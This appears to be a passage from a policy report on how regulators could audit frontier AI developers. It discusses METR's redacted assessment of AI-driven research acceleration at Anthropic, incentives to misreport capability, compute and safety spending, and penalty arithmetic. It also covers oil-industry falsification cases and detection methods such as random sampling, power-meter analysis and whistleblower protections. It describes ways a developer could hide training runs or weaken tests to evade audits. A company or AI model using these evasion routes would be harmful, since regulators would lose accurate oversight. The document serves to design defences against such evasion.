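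Records of work avoid some of these problems. METR's *Notes* describes how Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on their productivity gains. Anthropic counts the code its engineers produce, which in the second quarter of 2026 was about eight times as much per engineer per day as before AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

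Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that the eightfold increase still implies that individual researchers more than doubled their output. Others at METR disagree, and the dispute depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments. If engineers once spent half their time coding, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their code output. An eightfold increase means that either they need less of the other work per line of code or much of the new code is worth little. An auditor can't tell which from a count of lines and would have to look at what the code was for.

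### Company figures and unreleased models

Anthropic published several figures for its acceleration before METR did. For Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic compared how fast its index grew before and after a chosen date. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the result was 1.86 or 4.28, depending on which date the company chose. With a late date, the new rate is based on only a few recent models, so one unusually good model can dominate it. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more, and the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

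Including unreleased models could raise that figure to METR's 1.9, as an invented example shows. Suppose the index used to rise by one point a month. By July 2026, nine months after the change, the best released model scores 15.3 points higher than the best model did at the time of the change, which is 1.7 times the earlier rate. An unreleased model that finishes training in October scores 22.8 points higher after 12 months, or 1.9 times the earlier rate. Both figures are correct, but a regulator who saw only released models would be three months behind.

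The delay could be much longer if a company kept its best models for internal use. A reporting rule should therefore cover every model above a certain size from the day its training ends. It should also set the date that separates the earlier period from the later one, or require results for several dates. Otherwise a company could choose between 1.86 and 4.28 using the same test scores.

### What METR could publish

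METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. The published version is heavily redacted because their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information.

METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions about risk without Anthropic's approval, to state that the company had made redactions, and to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says that this table and its other explanations cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

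Anthropic made no redactions to the May review, but it could have vetoed the whole review, a power that METR wanted to remove from future agreements. The *Frontier Risk Report*, METR's earlier assessment of the AI agents used inside four companies, stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers of that report had most of what they needed to dispute its conclusions. By November METR could publish its conclusions freely, but readers could see much less of the evidence for them.

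METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Members of METR's team disagreed about the conclusions. A second group with the same access might have reached a different figure without either group making a mistake.

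There are still some reasons to trust METR. It refuses developers' money, and its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration until the evidence changed their minds. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions especially frustrated METR's critics because it relied on Anthropic's cooperation. One sceptic said the report was "missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the public debate urgently needed far more concrete evidence.

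Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He said that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that the company was still weighing.

The second reason is serious, because if a method has doubled a company's rate of progress, publishing it could speed up the whole industry. But both reasons apply to publication, not to a confidential report to a regulator that can keep secrets. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks legislators should want to see the unredacted report. A law could make such access routine by requiring the auditor to send its full report to the regulator and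 letting the developer redact only the public version.

### The August report and Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said it had not reached that threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was noticeably less confident than in February, partly because its best tests had become too easy.

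METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, which let it see the gap between the public wording and the private estimate. In the review it published on 5 November, the same day as its assessment, it concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR could not fully correct the public's impression, because the redactions also limited how precisely it could describe the acceleration.

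On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. The policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company based its statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, and Cotra thought the company had passed it.

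This wording avoids a long argument over whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1, which the evidence could not have settled. A regulator could use similar wording, so that a threshold applies as soon as a company expects to reach it. But outsiders find an expectation even harder to check than a measurement, so the company would have to file its forecasts in advance for an auditor to compare later with what happened.

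According to Rodriguez, Anthropic had planned that by the time it met the threshold, it would have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers and would monitor everything that happened in its own AI development. In the filing, it said only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of its rate of progress within weeks, including where it stood against its policy and what new safety and security measures it was taking. To correct the impression left by the August report, that analysis would have to include the company's central estimate, the range around it and the models the estimate covers.

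## Detecting and deterring false reports

METR could compare Anthropic's public wording with its private estimate because the company handed over both. A developer set on deceiving its auditor would withhold the true estimate and the records behind it. The regulator would then have to rely on evidence the developer doesn't control, and on penalties large enough that lying isn't worth the risk.

### Different figures for different readers

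A developer's reasons to misreport depend on who will read the figure. A capability score or compute total just below a legal threshold avoids delays and extra safeguards. A high figure for safety spending makes the company look responsible and might satisfy a legal minimum. Investors and customers pay for capability, so they are likely to get the most flattering score.

| Figure | Temptation when reporting to a safety regulator | Where the company may lean the other way |
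|---|---|---|
| Capability | Understate | Share prospectus, sales material |
| Training compute | Understate | Announcements about the size of its computing clusters |
| Safety spending | Overstate | Presentations that describe the same projects as product development |
| Incidents | Understate | Insurance claims |

Developers have a motive to play up a model's capabilities to investors and play them down to regulators. A regulator can use this by requiring a developer to file what it told investors and large customers about the same model, and to explain any differences. Suppose a company tells investors that its new model completes 40% more hacking tasks than the last one, but tells the regulator that cyber risk has not materially changed. Both statements could be honest if they describe different versions of the model, or the model with and without its safeguards, but the company would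 have to explain this in writing. To hide a capability from the regulator without creating a discrepancy, the developer would also have to undersell it to investors, which makes the lie more expensive. The method is little use for a model that the company keeps for itself and never advertises.

Companies also adjust their positions on reporting rules to their audience. When the Trump administration announced plans to repeal the federal greenhouse gas reporting system, many oil and gas companies publicly urged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to keep it. Agency records described by the National Security Archive (2026) show that the industry was also privately pressing the EPA to weaken the methane reporting requirements. These positions are compatible because a company can value the credibility the database gives it and still want to report less. But the public learned about the private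 lobbying only through a freedom of information request.

### When a false report pays

Suppose a false report brings a developer a gain V, the chance that someone detects and proves the falsehood is p, and the penalty is L. If the developer keeps the gain even when caught, lying doesn't pay as long as

p × L > V.

If the developer loses the gain when caught, the condition is easier to meet:

p × (V + L) > V.

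*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on AI agents that report to one another, derives the second version and also accounts for the work of preparing each kind of report. A smaller penalty is enough to deter a falsehood that takes a lot of work to support.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets penalties under SB 53 of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. They cover false statements, missing documents, unreported incidents and failure to follow the company's own safety framework. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones are also prohibited from lying about catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million among the changes legislators made to address opposition.

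To see how $1 million compares with a possible gain, take a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue whose new model will raise that by 10%. Releasing the model a month early brings in about $83 million, or roughly $50 million in profit at an assumed margin of 60%. These are the penalties that would deter a false report worth $50 million:

| Chance of detection and proof | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain |
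|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $450 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | $4.95 billion |

A $1 million penalty would not deter this developer, even if detection were certain, unless the developer also had to give up its gain. If it did, the chance of detection would still have to be at least 98% to deter it. Even the smallest company subject to the penalty, with revenue just over $500 million, takes in more than $1 million a day.

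The Attorney General might count one false figure as several violations if it appears in several documents, but it would take 500 violations to reach $500 million. Lost customers and investor lawsuits could cost a developer far more than the fine. But those losses depend on the falsehood becoming public, and much of what developers file with the state is confidential.

### Lower penalties for owning up

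Raising the penalty costs less than raising the chance of detection, which requires more inspectors. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that a regulator can save more by reducing the penalty for violators who confess.

In their model, the regulator examines people with probability p and fines violators s, so a violator expects to pay p × s. The regulator now offers a reduced fine r to anyone who admits the violation, and sets

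r = p × s.

In the model, violators lose nothing by confessing and are assumed to do so. The average penalty for breaking the rule is the same as before, so the same people break it, but the regulator no longer has to examine those who have confessed.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 sites break a rule, the fine is $1 million, and the regulator inspects 10% of sites at $20,000 each. The 100 inspections cost $2 million. If the regulator offers a reduced fine of $100,000 for confessing, the 200 violators confess and it inspects 10% of the other 800 sites, which costs $1.6 million. Violators who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the $1 million fine.

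The reduced fine works only if the regulator keeps inspecting. With no chance of detection, the matching fine for confessing would be zero. If the regulator set r well below p × s, breaking the rule would become cheaper. Kaplow and Shavell also noted that the advantage of self-reporting could be larger than in their model or disappear, depending on how the regulator enforces the law. If every developer were audited annually, self-reporting would save few inspections. Their result is more useful for safety incidents, which can be numerous and hard to find without searching a company's internal records.

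### Falsified reports in Colorado and Texas

In Colorado, two environmental consultancies altered laboratory results in clean-up reports for old oil and gas well sites between 2021 and 2024. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that the state had found 3,275 false data points on 683 laboratory reports, covering 404 locations. In one case, well water contained 1,010 micrograms of benzene, which causes cancer, but the report gave 4.55, below the limit of 5. On a farm beside an irrigation canal, false readings let the operator switch off a clean-up system in 2023.

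The regulator's routine reviews uncovered none of this. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), one of the consultancies told the oil companies Chevron and Civitas in July 2024 that an employee had manipulated data, and the companies then told the state. Hofmann (2026), in *Colorado Cut $11.4 Million in Penalties for Oil Firms*, traces the discovery to a contractor's lawyers, who approached the Attorney General's office that month.

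The Texas case came to light after Jacob Dean, who worked for Aghorn Operating, and his wife Natalee died of hydrogen sulphide poisoning in October 2019 at one of the company's sites near Odessa. Federal investigators later found that a related company, Kodiak Roustabout, had given the state well integrity test results that came from other wells, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Oilfield Company and Executive Plead Guilty in Hydrogen Sulfide Deaths*. The Justice Department's *United States v. Aghorn Operating, Inc., et al* (2025) records a $400,000 fine for Kodiak's false statement. A vice-president of both companies served five months for endangering people through negligence, not for the false tests. A third party also had to conduct or witness at least 33 of Aghorn's later tests.

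Nobody knows how common such fraud is. E&E News, Politico's energy and environment news service, asked 21 state and five federal agencies about it, and 15 replied. Texas had referred 81 cases of false data for enforcement since 2020. Utah and Virginia said they had never seen any, while Oklahoma and Louisiana had not kept count. Typing errors and badly logged data were much more common than deliberate fraud. These answers partly reflect how hard each state looked. Adam Peltz of the Environmental Defense Fund told E&E News that the Colorado disclosures raise the question of whether regulators would have found the fraud on their own.

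The Colorado Energy and Carbon Management Commission treats falsified records and economic benefit as reasons for a higher penalty. Hofmann reports that six operators facing a combined $13.4 million in penalties will pay less than $2 million, about half of it towards public projects. Officials wanted to encourage companies to disclose future violations, and blamed the contractors for the falsification, although state rules make operators responsible for their contractors' work. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the commission's enforcement manager defended settlement discounts as standard practice but agreed that the commission had suspended an unusually large share of the penalties. One of the five commissioners voted against the deals and called the falsification "purposeful, not negligent".

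By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, charging 15% of the full penalty preserves deterrence if violators would otherwise have about a 15% chance of being caught. By the time the operators came forward, the contractors had already started talking, so the chance of exposure was much higher. Large discounts at that stage weaken deterrence because they go to companies that would probably have had to pay in full. An AI regulator could offer its largest discount to a developer that reports a problem before anyone outside the company knows of it, and a smaller one once a contractor, employee or auditor has disclosed it.

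### What random checks can find

Colorado's regulator could have found the fraud with a small random sample. If 5% of records are wrong, each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing. The chance that 59 checks all find nothing is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%,

so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. At an early count, the false data affected 350 of 6,700 well sites in Weld County, or 5.2%. Comparing the filings for 59 random sites with the laboratories' own copies would have had about a 96% chance of exposing the fraud. The contractor's copies would have been useless for this, because the contractor had altered them. The state has since begun auditing laboratory reports and hired forensic specialists to develop electronic checks.

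The auditor needs far more checks to detect rarer problems: 299 if 1% of the records are wrong and 2,995 if 0.1% are. A clean sample of 59 supports the conclusion that fewer than 5% of the records are wrong, but this offers little assurance when a single false record could conceal a dangerous model.

Suppose a developer lists 2,000 computing jobs, one of which is a large training run disguised as something else. A random sample of 59 jobs has only a 3% chance of including that run. If the developer left the run off the list, the chance is zero however many listed jobs the auditor checks.

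Sampling chip-hours instead of jobs helps an auditor find hidden training runs. The auditor picks random hours on random chips and asks the developer to show what each chip was running. If a hidden run used 5% of the developer's chip-hours, 59 picks have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar approach, in which data centre operators register their workloads and show that enough of their chip-hours went to something other than a large training run. The auditor still needs a complete list of chips and a way to recognise training.

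Auditors cannot detect a weak test by sampling transcripts, however large the sample. If a developer gave its model ten minutes for tasks that need two hours, all 59 sampled transcripts will still match the reported score.

### Power meters and cloud bills

Some evidence about a data centre is outside its operator's control. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat the same cycle of work, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter could detect this pattern. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as serving customers, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second. Even when the operator used the most effective of eight disguises, the method detected at least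 87% of runs over a day. It has yet to be shown to work in a real data centre, where other equipment might obscure the signal.

In a second experiment, on real hardware, Kimpson (2026), *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an AI chip for 23.4 hours, using a sensor outside the cable. A program learned the chip's current patterns when it was idle or answering queries, then flagged at least 99.9% of the periods when the chip was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning, the program can miss later training without any warning. An auditor would therefore have to control that first recording.

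Electricity bills provide a cruder check on a reported compute total. In the earlier example, 30,000 chips ran for 50 days. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the run would consume about 50 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reported only half of the run, about 25 gigawatt-hours would be unexplained. That gap would be obvious at a site that did little else, but could go unnoticed in the bill of a much larger site. Neither site's bill would reveal compute misreported by a few per cent near a threshold.

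Oil regulators can similarly use satellites to check companies' figures for the gas they burn off at wells. Such a check is useful only if an agency adopts it. PBS reports that the US Government Accountability Office recommended this one in 2004 and was still warning about inconsistent tracking of gas emissions in 2016.

Cloud providers can check their customers' claims against billing records. But a developer that needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations could buy 4 × 10²⁵ from each of three providers, and none of them would see a run above the American threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies coordination between providers as the main difficulty. It proposes identity checks that cover who ultimately owns each customer, which would let a regulator add the purchases together. It also suggests using infrared imaging to find undeclared data centres by their heat.

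### Whistleblowers and signatures

Employees may know that a figure is false when no meter could reveal it, for example because the company deliberately made a test too easy. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. Anonymity offers limited protection if only a few people in the company know the true figure.

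An engineer who exports usage logs or an accountant who decides what counts as safety spending might fall outside the law's definition. California's general labour law also protects employees who report violations, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections. In Colorado, contractors exposed the fraud. An AI regulator should protect anyone with access to the records, including data centre technicians and employees of outside testing firms.

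A reward could help compensate employees who expose false reports, since exposing an employer may end a career. A reward of 10% of SB 53's maximum penalty would be $100,000, which is little compensation for a well-paid AI researcher. The same share of a $500 million penalty would be $50 million, enough to make almost any conspiracy hard to sustain.

Most of the state oil regulators that answered E&E News require operators to sign a statement that their reports are accurate. That signature gives little assurance if the signer just trusts a contractor. A law against knowingly filing false figures also gives executives a reason to avoid finding out whether a figure is false. A developer's signing officer should therefore have to state what they checked, who extracted the data and what the figure leaves out, and should be liable for signing without reasonable inquiry.

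Honest mistakes need different treatment, because companies will hide them if every correction leads to a fine. SB 53 lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more. A regulator could extend this to all reported figures and waive the penalty if the developer corrects the error before an auditor asks about it. The waiver should not let the developer keep what it gained from the error. If a wrong compute total let the developer release a model three months early, it could still lose the profit from those months.

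The regulator should also record whether each correction raises or lowers the reported figure. Honest errors in a compute total should be about as likely to be too low as too high, so the probability that they would lead a company to raise its figure in at least nine of ten corrections is about 1%.

### Whether heavy penalties lead to less testing

Kolt and colleagues' warning that disclosure duties may deter developers from testing applies with more force when the penalties are heavy. A developer cannot lie about a result it doesn't have. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a capability that would delay release by a month, at a cost of $50 million. An honest developer expects the test to cost it

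$1 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $11 million.

A developer that skips a test for dangerous capabilities saves the cost of running it and can truthfully report that it knows of none. Raising the penalty for false statements from $1 million to $500 million would not change this.

The most direct response is to require specific tests and, in this example, set the fine for skipping one above $11 million. A default ceiling, like the one in the earlier scheme for capability scores, would have a similar effect without a fine. The law should also penalise false reporting rather than bad results, so that a developer that finds a danger and reports it promptly is no worse off legally than one that never looked.

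SB 53 already offers some leverage against deliberate ignorance. Its good-faith exception covers only reasonable statements, and a company that avoided an obvious test would have trouble showing that its statement was. It is much harder to penalise a developer for missing a danger that nobody had thought to test for. Outside evaluators with their own budgets can look for such dangers, because they don't lose money when a release is delayed. A regulator could also require developers to report how much compute and staff time they spend on testing, and order an audit if either fell sharply after penalties rose.
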